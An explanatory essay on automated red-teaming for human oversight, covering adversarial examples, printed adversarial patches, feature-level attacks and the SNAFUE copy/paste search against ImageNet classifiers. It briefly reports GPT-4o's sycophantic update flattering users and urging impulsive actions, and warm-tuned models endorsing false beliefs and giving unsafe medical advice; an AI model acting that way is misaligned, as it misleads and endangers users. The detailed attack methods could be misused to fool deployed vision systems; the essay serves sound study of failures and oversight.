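# Automated red-teaming as an aid to human oversight of AI systems

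## Why overseers need failures they can understand

Automated red-teaming uses a program to search for inputs on which an AI system fails. The system may be a chatbot, an agent that writes and runs code, or an image classifier, which assigns each photograph to one of a fixed list of categories. Some searches only produce a failure count or examples for retraining. Others serve a person who supervises the system and must decide whether to release it, where to restrict it or what to repair. A failure is far more useful to that person when it comes with a description, such as "mistakes envelopes for cartons when there is a cat in the picture", because the description also covers photographs that nobody has tried.

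Almost all of these systems are neural networks. A neural network passes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, through layers of simple arithmetic to produce an output. The output depends on the network's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers that training gradually adjusts until the network gets mostly right outputs on a large set of examples. Fine-tuning is a later, shorter round of training on extra data. A large language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, learns from text and produces text in response to a prompt. Nobody writes the rules that such a network ends up following. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, note that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output. Developers therefore learn what a network does mainly by testing it.

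### What a good test score leaves out

Developers usually test a network on a test set, a collection of examples with known answers that they kept out of training. A network that gets 90% of them right will probably get about 90% right on other inputs from the same source, but the score doesn't show how well it will do on inputs from elsewhere. In *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022) note that test sets typically miss failures caused by inputs unlike the training data, deliberate attacks, and spurious features, which are cues that happen to accompany the right answer in the data. For example, if every envelope in both the training set and the test set lay on a bare wooden desk, a network that had learned to recognise the desk instead of the envelope would still label every envelope correctly.

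Adding more data helps only with situations that somebody thought to collect. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) points out that many tools for explaining networks have the same limitation. Those tools analyse behaviour on a dataset, so they can reveal only the effects of features that the user could sample in advance.

OpenAI had this problem in April 2025, when it released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company's standing evaluations and a trial with a small number of users had generally looked good, but some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. Although staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy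 for some time, no evaluation in the release process tracked it. The testers therefore had no measurement to support their concern, and the company went ahead with the release. It began to withdraw the update within days.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar failure in language models that researchers had fine-tuned to sound warm. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a user's false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice. They still scored about as well as their more reliable counterparts on benchmarks, the standard test sets developers use to compare models.

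One response is to keep testing until surprises become rare, and there are now good statistical methods for deciding when to stop. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) treat the problem like a naturalist's count of species. The developer runs the system on tasks drawn from realistic use and records each new kind of failure. The aim is to estimate the missing mass, which is the probability that the next session will bring a kind not yet seen. The classic Good-Turing estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of sessions. If eight kinds have each turned up once in 400 sessions, the estimate is 2%. Li and colleagues replace this with an upper bound that remains valid however often the developer checks it and whenever testing stops.

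Testers can use the bound to decide how long to test, but it is only partial evidence that the system is safe. A failure that occurs once in a million sessions adds almost nothing to the missing mass, yet it would occur about ten times a day in a service with ten million daily sessions. The bound also doesn't show what the unseen failures look like, so an overseer can't use it to work out what to repair.

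### Red-teaming and scalable oversight

Red-teaming is a deliberate search for failures. Verma, Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)*, trace the practice to American military simulations of the 1960s, in which a red team played the adversary. They compare ordinary evaluation to running a program's existing tests, and red-teaming to discovering bugs and writing new tests for them. People first red-teamed chatbots by hand, and the results depended heavily on who was on the team and what instructions they had. In automated red-teaming, a program generates the inputs. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) reports that automation makes red-teaming much broader and easier to repeat. Finding no failures is still weak evidence of safety, whether people or a program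 did the searching. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that red teams often miss bugs, particularly when they have limited access or resources.

People can't read everything that AI systems produce, which is part of why easier searching for failures matters. Scalable oversight is the field that develops methods for supervising AI systems whose outputs are too many or too difficult for people to check unaided. It has focused mostly on difficulty. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. In one family of proposals, two AI debaters argue opposite sides before a human judge. Bowman and colleagues tested a simpler method, in which people could question an unreliable chatbot while answering hard multiple-choice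 questions. People using the chatbot scored about 10 percentage points higher than the chatbot alone, and up to 36 points higher than the same people working unaided.

The volume of AI output may be a more urgent problem for overseers than its difficulty. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. They argue that this volume threatens to overwhelm human review long before AI output becomes too hard for experts to understand.

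Automated red-teaming mostly helps overseers handle the volume of a system's outputs. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell present their search method as a tool for scalable human oversight. A person cannot inspect a million outputs but can read twenty sentences about where a system goes wrong, so the method's value depends on whether those sentences are true.

### Who does what in a search

Search methods work in very different ways, but they share four roles. A generator proposes candidate inputs. The target, the system under test, responds to each one. A judge decides whether the response counts as a failure. A person reads the result.

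The generator may be an image-generation model, a language model, or an auditing agent, which is a language model that uses tools to plan and run its own tests. A search can find only the failures its generator can propose. A generator's coverage is the share of the target's possible failures that it has a real chance of proposing. Nobody can calculate coverage from the search's results alone.

For an image classifier, the judge may be a single line of code that compares the output with the correct label. Judging whether a chatbot's answer is sycophantic is much harder, and the judge is then often another language model, which makes errors of its own. The *Systematic Review* cautions that a high measured rate of successful attacks may reflect a weak judge more than a weak target. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of this problem by restricting its search to questions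 with checkable answers, but this excludes open-ended behaviour.

The names of the roles vary from paper to paper. Huang and colleagues call their judge a verifier, while *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a fully automated framework whose only roles are attackers, targets and a jury of several models. If a search is meant to support oversight, its roles should also include the human reader, because a finding that the reader misunderstands does no good.

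How well a generator can direct its search for failures depends on its access to the target. With black-box access, it can use only the target's inputs and outputs, as an ordinary customer would. With white-box access, it can also use the target's weights and its latents, which are the numbers the network computes between input and output. A program can then calculate gradients, which show how much a tiny change to each number in the input would raise or lower a chosen output. Gradients allow the search to move steadily towards a failure, whereas a black-box search has to guess and try again.

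Latents from a late layer can also serve as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents an input, arranged so that inputs the network treats alike lie close together. Researchers commonly measure closeness by cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings when they are treated as arrows. It equals 1 when the arrows point the same way. When inputs that should be far apart have similar embeddings, this can expose a fault in the network. In *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023) found that CLIP, a network that embeds both text and images, gave very similar embeddings to captions describing a shelf with a few books and a shelf with many. Image generators that relied on CLIP to encode their captions also confused the two.

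### What makes a failure interpretable

Huang and colleagues distinguish a failure case, a single input that the target gets wrong, from a failure mode, a recurring pattern of errors with a common cause. A person who reads a thousand failure cases learns about those inputs, but needs to know the pattern to predict how the target will handle a new one.

An interpretable failure is one that a person can describe in words, with a description that predicts failures on new inputs. In practice, the failure also has to suggest something to do. All three properties appear in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022), which introduces AdaVision, a tool that helps people find errors in image systems.

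A failure is describable if the inputs that cause it share a feature a person can name, such as snow covering half of a stop sign. A faint pattern of altered pixels that looks like static is not describable in this sense, even if it reliably causes the network to make errors.

Appealing descriptions of failures often don't hold for new inputs. Many automatic tools sort a network's errors into clusters and write a caption for each, and Gao and colleagues cite earlier findings that such clusters can overfit to a few mistaken examples. Among several hundred errors, a handful will share a red car or a striped shirt by chance, and "fails on red cars" will sound as plausible as a true description. The remedy is to test the description on new inputs. *Where World Models Break* (2026), a study of networks that predict how a simulated environment will develop, reran selected failures with new random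 seeds and on neighbouring inputs to exclude those that rested on one noisy trial. To help describe where a pattern of failure stops, Huang and colleagues also pair failures from the edge of a cluster with the most similar inputs that the target handled correctly.

A description of a failure can be true and general but still too vague to act on. "Makes more mistakes on hard questions" would hold for new inputs, but a developer couldn't use it to decide what to fix. Gao and colleagues give the more useful example of driving systems that fail in unusual weather. Developers who know this can limit where the cars go and add simulated bad weather to their testing. AdaVision's users also found failures that could be repaired. Fine-tuning a classifier on them raised its accuracy on those groups of images from 72.6% to 91.2%, with no loss of overall accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of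 labelled photographs.

### Scoring a description

The predictive part of the definition has a simple measure. Take new inputs that fit the description and find the failure rate. Take matched inputs, as similar as possible except that they do not fit, and find the failure rate again. The score is the difference:

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{failures among inputs that fit}}{\text{inputs that fit}} - \frac{\text{failures among matched inputs}}{\text{matched inputs}}$$

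Suppose a search has turned up several photographs of envelopes that a classifier got wrong, and a person looking through them writes that a cat in the picture makes the classifier misread envelopes. To check, the person takes 100 envelope photographs that were not used in the search and adds a cat to 50 and a dog of the same size to the other 50. The classifier fails on 30 of the cat pictures and 4 of the dog pictures. The score is the difference between the two failure rates, 0.60 − 0.08 = 0.52.

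A score of 1 would mean the description separates failures from successes perfectly, and a score near 0 would mean it has no predictive value. The score of 0.52 is a rough estimate because each group has only 50 pictures. Its standard error is about 0.08, which gives a 95% range of roughly 0.36 to 0.68, well above zero.

The dog pictures help show whether the failure is specific to cats. If the classifier had failed on 28 of them, the score would have dropped to 0.60 − 0.56 = 0.04, even with the same failure rate on the cat pictures. The person could then reasonably conclude that any animal, or perhaps any object pasted over an envelope, causes the classifier to fail, and would have to write a new description and test it.

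Published measures resemble this one and differ mainly in the comparison. The cat example comes from Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, who found that adding cats to pictures of envelopes made an ImageNet classifier label them as cartons. Their success rate is the share of altered pictures that receive the intended wrong label, minus the share of unaltered pictures that also receive it. This removes mistakes the network would have made anyway, but the score still includes any effect of pasting in an object, whatever the object is. Gao and colleagues call a group of images a bug when its failure rate is far above the rate for images in general. This comparison is looser, because a group can differ from images in general in many ways besides the one in its name. Tong and colleagues have a language model write 82 new pairs of captions from each description and count how many pairs CLIP wrongly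 embeds as near-duplicates, without subtracting a baseline.

None of these scores measures how often a failure will occur in use. If only one photograph in ten million showed an envelope with a cat on it, the score would still be 0.52. An overseer deciding what to fix first also needs that frequency, and has to get it from records of how people use the system.

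## From invisible noise to features a person can name, 2013–2021

The first automated searches for errors in modern image classifiers succeeded almost every time, yet people could learn very little from what they found. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, started with a photograph that a network labelled correctly. They then looked for the smallest change to its pixels that would produce a chosen wrong label:

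$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=\hat{y}, \quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

Here $x$ is the photograph, written as a list of $m$ brightness values between 0 and 1, and $r$ is the change to each value. The classifier $f$ must give the altered photograph the intended wrong label $\hat{y}$, called the target class. The size of the change, $\|r\|_2$, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The exact minimum is hard to compute, so Szegedy and colleagues approximated it. They used gradients to reduce a weighted sum of the size of the change and a loss, which falls as the classifier's confidence in the wrong label (the probability it assigns to that label) rises. They then adjusted the weighting to find roughly the smallest change that still worked.

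The search worked on every image tested, in every network studied. AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, labelled a whole set of altered photographs "ostrich", though people could hardly tell them from the originals. The average change was about 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two steps on the usual 256-level scale. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples.

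Random noise does much less harm than adversarial changes. Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, yet a network still classified 51% correctly. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. One early explanation is that networks respond to small changes in a nearly linear way. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels holds about 150,000 numbers. Gradients show which way to change each number to cause an error, so the effects of 150,000 tiny changes add up, while the effects of random changes mostly cancel out.

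An overseer learns from the images misclassified as ostriches that the classifier is fragile, but not which photographs it will misclassify next, because the change to each image looks like faint static even when magnified.

### What the noise contains

The static carries information, however. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) slightly altered training pictures so that a network mislabelled them, then gave the pictures those wrong labels. To a person, the new training set looked full of mistakes, such as a dog labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these pictures still did well on ordinary, correctly labelled test pictures. The dog's visible shape could not have taught it to recognise cats, so the invisible change must have carried information about them.

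Ilyas and colleagues call such information a non-robust feature. In their definition, a feature is any function $\phi$ that turns a picture $x$ into a number. With two possible labels, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robust if it still does so after the worst small change $\delta$ that an attacker may make:

$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}[\,y\,\phi(x)\,]\ge\rho>0 \qquad\qquad \text{robust: } \mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\, y\,\phi(x+\delta)\big]\ge\gamma>0$$

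A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, whether or not people can perceive it. A pixel-level adversarial example therefore contains evidence of what a network has learned, but in a form people can't read.

Some adversarial examples don't use such features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) compared each attacked network with four others that had the same design and training but different random starting weights. A change to the input that also shifts the other networks' outputs probably exploits a feature of the data, whereas one that affects only the attacked network more likely exploits a flaw in its particular weights. For examples built to affect only one network, small random crops, rotations and colour shifts restored the correct label about 86% of the time. Ordinary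 adversarial examples kept their wrong label about 95% of the time under the same treatment.

Developers can make a classifier more resistant to adversarial examples by training it on them, a method called adversarial training, but this lowers its accuracy on ordinary inputs. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports that the most robust classifiers available are still 4.6 to 15.1 percentage points less accurate on ordinary inputs than the median classifier without such training.

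### Stickers and baseballs

An attacker who doesn't mind being noticed has more freedom. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, dropped the requirement that the change be invisible and searched for a small picture, or patch, that would produce the intended label wherever somebody put it:

$$p^{*}=\arg\max_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\big[\log \Pr(\hat{y}\mid A(p,x,l,t))\big]$$

The function $A$ rotates or resizes the patch $p$ by a random transformation $t$ and pastes it into a random photograph $x$ at a random location $l$. The search adjusts the patch's pixels to raise the average log-probability of the intended label. Because the photograph, position and angle keep changing, the patch can't depend on the details of any one scene, and it can still work when printed. Brown and colleagues photographed a banana on a table, and the classifier VGG16 labelled the photograph "banana"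 with 97% confidence. When they put a printed sticker of the patch on the table, VGG16 labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence.

They also tested a picture of a real toaster as a control, and it worked much less well than the patches. Their explanation is that ImageNet photographs often show several objects but carry only one label, so a classifier learns to pick out the most conspicuous object. The search can make a patch more conspicuous to the network than any real object. Security researchers still study this kind of attack. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025), for example, tests plain black and white stickers placed at the same spot on every street sign.

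An adversarial patch lets an overseer describe a failure as "the model fails when this sticker is in the picture". But the description covers only that sticker, which nobody would photograph by chance. The overseer would learn more from an ordinary object that had the same effect.

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, found several such objects by hand. They ran a million ImageNet photographs through the classifier InceptionV1 and recorded its latents at one random position in each. They arranged the latents on a flat map with similar ones close together, divided the map into a grid, and averaged the latents in each cell. For each average, they computed a picture that would produce it. The result, an activation atlas, is a map of the visual patterns the network responds to. It can show which patterns push the network towards one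 label rather than another.

Researchers comparing "grey whale" with "great white shark" noticed a pattern on the shark side that resembled the red stitching on a baseball. The network apparently used the same latents for the stitching and for a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. When they pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the top label became "great white shark". With a larger baseball, it became "baseball". When they compared "frying pan" with "wok", noodles appeared on the wok side, probably because the training photographs showed noodles in woks more often than in frying pans. Both patterns allow copy/paste attacks, in which somebody pastes one natural image into another and the classifier mislabels the result.

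Carter and colleagues tested ten pasted pictures for each pair of labels on 1,000 photographs. They compared each pasted picture with a patch of random noise, to check that it wasn't just covering up the original object. About two in five photographs changed to the intended label. OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases* reports a success rate of 45% for the noodles and up to 93% for some of the other pictures.

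These figures are lower than those for the best adversarial patches, but they support a claim that a person can use, which is that this classifier treats noodles as evidence of a wok. Someone still had to notice the right spot on a large map. Carter and colleagues caution that many comparisons reveal nothing similar, that they tested only one network, and that a different approach would probably work better for a systematic search.

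### Searching with an image generator

Two years later, in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) used the automatic search behind adversarial patches to look for features a person could name. Their inspiration was butterflies whose wing eyespots startle predators. An eyespot works on many predators in many settings, and anyone can describe it.

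Their main change was to adjust the latents of an image generator instead of adjusting pixels directly. They used BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet. It was trained against a second network, the discriminator, which was trained to tell generated pictures from real photographs. BigGAN turns random numbers into a picture through a series of layers, and the latents are the values passed between those layers. Changing them alters shapes, colours and textures rather than single pixels, because the remaining layers turn the changed latents into something that looks roughly like a photograph.

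The search against the target, an ImageNet classifier called ResNet50, goes as follows:

1. Start from a picture that BigGAN generates, and add an adjustable change $\delta$ to the latents in one of its layers.
2. Run the remaining layers to get a square patch, which will cover one sixteenth of a photograph.
3. Vary the patch at random with blur, noise, rotation and shifts in colour and perspective, and paste it into a random photograph at a random place.
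4. Run the target on the result and compute the loss.
5. Use gradients, traced back through both the target and the generator, to adjust $\delta$ slightly, and repeat with new photographs.

The search minimises this quantity:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\Big[L_{\text{x-ent}}\big(C(A(x,\delta,t,l)),\,\hat{y}\big)+L_{\text{reg}}\big(A(x,\delta,t,l)\big)\Big]$$

$C$ is the target classifier, and $A$ now generates the patch as well as pasting it in. The first term, the cross-entropy loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the classifier's confidence in the intended wrong label. The loss is 4.6 when that confidence is 1% and 0.03 when it is 97%, so reducing the loss pushes the classifier towards that label.

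On its own, this term could produce a patch for "fly" that simply looks like a fly, which would teach nobody anything. The second term therefore rewards patches that look like something else:

$$L_{\text{reg}}=\lambda_1\,TV(a)+\lambda_2\,L_{\text{fake}}(p)+\lambda_3\,H(p)-\lambda_4\,L_{\text{x-ent}}\big(C'(p),\,\hat{y}\big)$$

Here $a$ is the finished picture, and $p$ is the patch, cut out of $a$ and resized. The four $\lambda$ values set how much each part counts.

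- $TV$, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Keeping it low discourages the fine static of earlier attacks.
- $L_{\text{fake}}$ is low when the discriminator takes the patch for a real photograph.
- $H$ is the entropy, or spread, of the confidences that a second classifier $C'$ assigns to the patch. It is low when $C'$ settles on one label, so the patch should look like one particular thing.
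- The last part has a minus sign, so the search benefits when $C'$ does not give the patch the intended wrong label.

Casper and colleagues call the last three parts disguise terms. The disguise is meant to help people learn what else the classifier confuses with the intended label, and the search determines what each patch resembles. For $C'$ they used adversarially trained classifiers because these made the patches easier to interpret.

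They also tried two other ways of inserting a feature. One replaced a block of latents inside a generated picture, so that the feature appeared as part of the scene. The other cut out the part of the picture changed by this method and used it as an irregular patch. Square patches generally worked best.

### How well the patches worked

To find out which parts of the method mattered, Casper and colleagues compared the full method with six reduced versions. Five left out either the generator, one of the three disguise terms, or all three terms. The sixth left out the generator and all three terms, which made it the same as Brown and colleagues' pixel method. For each of the seven variants, they chose intended labels at random and searched until they had 250 disguised patches, which ResNet50 did not give the intended label when it processed them on their own. They then tested each patch on 100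 photographs.

The pixel method was the least effective of the seven at producing the intended label, and its patches passed the disguise check less often than those of most other variants. Patches from all the methods varied greatly in strength, partly because some labels are easier to produce than others. As a baseline, the researchers pasted in ordinary photographs of the intended class at the same size. ResNet50's mean confidence in the intended label was then only 0.0024, so adding a small picture of the right object to a random photograph has almost no effect on how the model labels it.

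The disguised patches also had some effect when printed. Casper and colleagues photographed printed patches with everyday objects such as a backpack, a banana and a toaster. Over 90 photographs, ResNet50's mean confidence in the intended label was 0.312. That is far above chance for a classifier with 1,000 labels, though the mean doesn't show how many photographs received the wrong label.

The comparison is weaker evidence of whether people could understand the patches. In place of human judges, the researchers used another classifier, Inception-v3, and measured how confidently it classified each patch. The full method and the variant without the discriminator term did best by that measure. But a classifier can be confident about a picture that baffles a person, so the copy/paste attacks are better evidence of interpretability.

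### The bee and the traffic light

In one of these attacks, Casper and colleagues searched for patches that would make ResNet50 label bees as flies. A pixel-level patch was a dense, fine pattern with no recognisable object, while the patches from the generator showed coloured circles. The researchers thought the circles looked like traffic lights, so they pasted a picture of a traffic light into a photograph of a bee. ResNet50's label changed from "bee", with 55% confidence, to "fly", with 97% confidence.

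The experiment answers a serious doubt about the method. People notice coloured circles in the patches, but the classifier might be responding to something else. The search can use anything that lowers the loss, and the total-variation term discourages fine patterns without ruling them out. A patch could therefore show circles and also contain a faint texture that alone causes the misclassification. Ilyas and colleagues' experiments make this quite plausible, since they found that networks rely on patterns people can't perceive. If the texture were responsible, "coloured circles turn bees into flies" would be a false description and would fail on new pictures.

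Casper and colleagues describe a patch meant to make a classifier output the label "pufferfish". The patch plainly shows a crane (the bird), and at full size the classifier labels it "crane". But its colouring and markings resemble a pufferfish, and these may stand out more when the patch is small and the crane's details have faded. A person who concluded that cranes make the classifier output "pufferfish" could easily be wrong.

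Pasting in a real object tests whether ResNet50 was responding to the feature that people had named or to a hidden texture that the search had built into the patches. Nobody had tuned the picture of the traffic light against ResNet50, so it was unlikely to contain such a texture, but it did have the named feature. The researchers had predicted from their description that the network would fail on this new kind of input, and it did.

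The test is imperfect because natural photographs contain non-robust features too, and because a person who tries several pictures of an object and keeps the best one is running a small search. Casper and colleagues tried ten natural pictures for each attack, then displayed results for the six photographs, out of 50, in which the pasted picture had raised confidence in the wrong label most. These results prove that the failures exist but not how often they happen. To get a failure rate, the researchers would have had to choose the traffic-light pictures in advance, report results for all 50 bee photographs, and paste an unrelated object of the same size into the same photographs for comparison. Carter and colleagues' test on 1,000 photographs, with noise patches as a control, was closer to this standard.

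Bees and flies also look alike, so a small change is enough to make the classifier mistake one for the other. Casper and colleagues report that their clearest successes came from related classes. In another of these, a blue object made the classifier label an Indian elephant as an African one.

For related classes, though, the search may work better than pictures of what a network associates with a label in general. Casper and colleagues also generated such pictures, by maximising the classifier's output for each label. They found only limited signs of traffic lights in the pictures for "fly", and no more blue in the pictures for "African elephant" than in those for "Indian elephant". Their patches had to work on photographs of bees, so the search favoured any feature that would make the classifier label a bee as a fly, including features that are not typical of flies.

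People still had to choose the two classes, look through the patches for a recurring motif, think of a natural object that resembled it, find pictures of that object and test them. In the 2021 version, an overseer who failed to connect the circles with traffic lights would have missed the failure, even though the search had worked. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell automated most of these steps the following year.

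When Casper and colleagues required a patch to work on any photograph, survive printing and look like something else, fewer patches succeeded, and they had to screen more of them. Even the disguised patches often had the slightly unnatural shapes typical of generated images. The researchers conclude that the generator's efficiency and quality ultimately limit this type of attack, since the search is limited to features that BigGAN can draw.

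## A search that needs a person only at the end, 2022

In 2022, Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell presented Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings (SNAFUE) at a workshop of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The program automates the manual steps of the 2021 method, so a person only has to interpret the final images.

The method uses a generated patch as a query, as a reverse image search uses an uploaded photograph. It searches a large collection of natural images for ones that the target encodes in nearly the same way as the patch. It then pastes the best matches into photographs to test whether they cause the same error.

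### The algorithm

Each attack has a source class, which is the true class of the photographs, and an intended wrong label. The target was ResNet18, a classifier trained on ImageNet. For one attack, the program goes through these steps:

1. Train 30 synthetic patches with the image generator BigGAN, as in the 2021 method, and keep the ten that fool the target best.
2. Run the ten patches and 265,457 natural images through the target. Record the 512 latents just before its output layer as the embedding of each.
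3. Weight the patch embeddings, so that the numbers on which the patches agree count for more.
4. Compute the cosine similarity between every natural image and each of the ten patches, and give the image the highest of its ten values.
5. Drop any natural image for which the target already ranks the intended label among its ten likeliest labels. Keep the 300 most similar images that remain.
6. Paste each of the 300 at random positions into 50 photographs of the source class. Keep the ten that most raise the target's confidence in the intended label.

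A person then looks at the ten images and works out what they have in common.

Nobody has to interpret the synthetic patches in SNAFUE, so Casper and colleagues kept only one of the 2021 method's three disguise terms, the one that stops a patch from looking like the intended label.

The natural images came mostly from ImageNet's validation photographs, a reduced version of ImageNet, and collections of textures and scenes. (The sizes listed for the separate sources add up to 20,000 fewer than the stated total.) The images need no labels, and the program has to embed them only once because every attack uses the same embeddings. Pasting all 265,457 images into 50 photographs would take about 13 million runs of the classifier per attack, while screening 300 takes 15,000.

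Step 3 uses two weights. Let $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ be the mean and standard deviation of the $j$th number in the embedding across the ten patches, and let $\delta_i$ be the average rise in confidence that patch $i$ causes. Then

$$w_j=\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{\sigma_j}{\mu_j}\right) \qquad\qquad h_i=\frac{\delta_i-\delta_{\min}}{\delta_{\max}-\delta_{\min}}$$

The program multiplies the $j$th number of every patch embedding by $w_j$, which is close to 1 when the patches agree on that number and 0 when they differ widely. It multiplies the whole embedding of patch $i$ by $h_i$, which is 1 for the strongest patch and 0 for the weakest. $h_i$ is meant to give strong patches more influence, but cosine similarity depends only on an embedding's direction, not its length. If the program applies the formulas as published, $h_i$ only removes the weakest patch.

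### The ranking step on a small example

Suppose the source class is "envelope", the intended label is "carton", and each embedding has only three numbers. The search has produced three synthetic patches:

- Patch A is (4, 2, 0) and raises confidence in "carton" by 0.6.
- Patch B is (4, 3, 0) and raises it by 0.4.
- Patch C is (4, 1, 6) and raises it by 0.2.

The first number is the same for all three, so its weight is 1. The second has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so its weight is 0.5. The third also has a mean of 2, but its standard deviation is about 3.5, so its weight is 0. After weighting, patch A becomes (4, 1, 0) and patch B becomes (4, 1.5, 0). Patch C drops out because it is the weakest. Halving patch B, as specified by $h_i$, doesn't change its direction.

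The program now compares four natural images with patches A and B. For the cat and patch A, the cosine similarity is

$$\frac{5\times4+1\times1+1\times0}{\sqrt{5^2+1^2+1^2}\,\sqrt{4^2+1^2+0^2}}=\frac{21}{21.4}=0.98$$

| Natural image | Embedding | Highest similarity | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardboard box | (6, 2, 0) | 1.00 | Dropped, because the target already sees a carton |
| Cat | (5, 1, 1) | 0.98 | Goes to screening |
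| Dog | (2, 4, 1) | 0.72 | Goes to screening if there is room for two |
| Brick wall | (1, 1, 5) | 0.25 | Ranked last |

The box is the best match, but it is a picture of a carton, so a classifier that labels it a carton has made no mistake. Without weights, the brick wall would have scored 0.93 because it resembles patch C, and it would have ranked above the dog.

A highly ranked image may not work, because the program has so far evaluated it only on its own. The screening in step 6 tests whether the image still changes the label when it covers about 15% of a photograph of something else.

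### How often the pasted images worked

In 2023, Casper and colleagues tried SNAFUE on all nine successful copy/paste attacks they knew of against ImageNet classifiers. Three came from the activation atlases of Carter and colleagues, three from the 2021 work on generated patches, and three from Hernandez and colleagues, who had described the internal units of networks in words. SNAFUE found natural images that worked for all nine, without human help. Most showed features similar to those in the original attack, and some showed features that nobody had reported. Carter and colleagues had studied InceptionV1 and the 2021 work had attacked ResNet50, so at least some of these faults probably come from training on ImageNet rather than from one particular network.

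People had already chosen the class pairs for those nine attacks. In a broader search, Casper and colleagues paired each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, as the source, with the five labels that ResNet18 most readily confused with it. This gave 5,000 attacks and 50,000 natural images. Success rates are again net of mistakes the network made without a patch.

Of the 50,000 images, 3,451 (6.9%) succeeded at least half the time. The best image from each attack did so in 963 of the 5,000 attacks, or about 19%. In all but one attack, at least one image fooled the classifier on at least one photograph, but this was easy to achieve because each attack had 500 combinations of image and photograph. The rates are probably a little high. ImageNet's validation set has 50 photographs per class, and the program used all 50 to pick the ten best images, so the researchers evidently measured success on the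 same photographs they had used to select the images.

As a control, they cut patches from the centres of photographs that showed the intended class, such as pieces of actual cartons, and screened them just as strictly. 10.4% of these patches succeeded at least half the time, so even a piece of the real object usually fails to change the label. The 6.9% for images without the object is about two-thirds of that rate, which makes it look better than it did alone.

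The comparison can't measure how much the ranking by similarity contributes. That would take a control in which the program draws 300 natural images at random, applies the same filter and screening, and keeps the best ten, because strict screening alone will turn up some images that work. The two kinds of success also mean different things, since "carton" is a defensible label for a picture of an envelope and part of a carton, but wrong for a picture of an envelope and a cat.

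The search did far worse on unrelated classes. To study how the vision systems of vehicles might miss pedestrians, Casper and colleagues paired ten classes of clothing with ten related to traffic, such as "trenchcoat" with "street sign". Only one of the 1,000 natural images succeeded at least half the time, although 54% of them worked on at least one photograph. The synthetic patches usually succeeded on more than half the photographs, so ResNet18 could be made to mistake a coat for a street sign. Casper and colleagues could not tell whether the search had missed suitable natural images or whether such images rarely have this effect between unrelated classes.

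### Two sources of error

The successful images often shared an obvious feature. Cats made the network mistake photocopiers for printers, as well as envelopes for cartons. Young children made it mistake a tandem bicycle for a tricycle. Black and white birds produced the label "killer whale", parallel lines produced "spatula", and red or orange cars produced "fiddler crab". Casper and colleagues report hundreds of sets of faults that are often this easy to describe, though they acknowledge picking the examples they display.

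They attribute the cats and the children to biased data. If many of ImageNet's carton photographs show a cat sitting in the carton, then a cat is evidence for "carton" within that dataset, and training rewards the network for using that evidence. The birds, lines and cars are harder to explain this way, since killer whales seldom appear beside black and white birds. The more likely cause is the network's representation, the way its latents encode images. A bird and a whale with the same colouring may produce such similar latents that the later layers can't distinguish them, as with the baseball stitching and the shark's teeth that Carter and colleagues found.

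The repair depends on the kind of fault. A developer could correct the first kind by adding photographs of cats without cartons and cartons without cats. For the second kind, the developer might have to train the network on the altered pictures or edit the part of it that confuses the two patterns. The researchers inferred the causes from the patches, so an overseer should check them before acting. A simple first check would be to count the cats in the carton photographs.

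### Five ways the search can fail

Casper and colleagues list five ways in which SNAFUE can fail to produce an informative result. The most basic is that the collection of natural images may lack the feature that causes the error. BigGAN no longer has to generate the final image, as it did in 2021, but SNAFUE can return only photographs from that collection.

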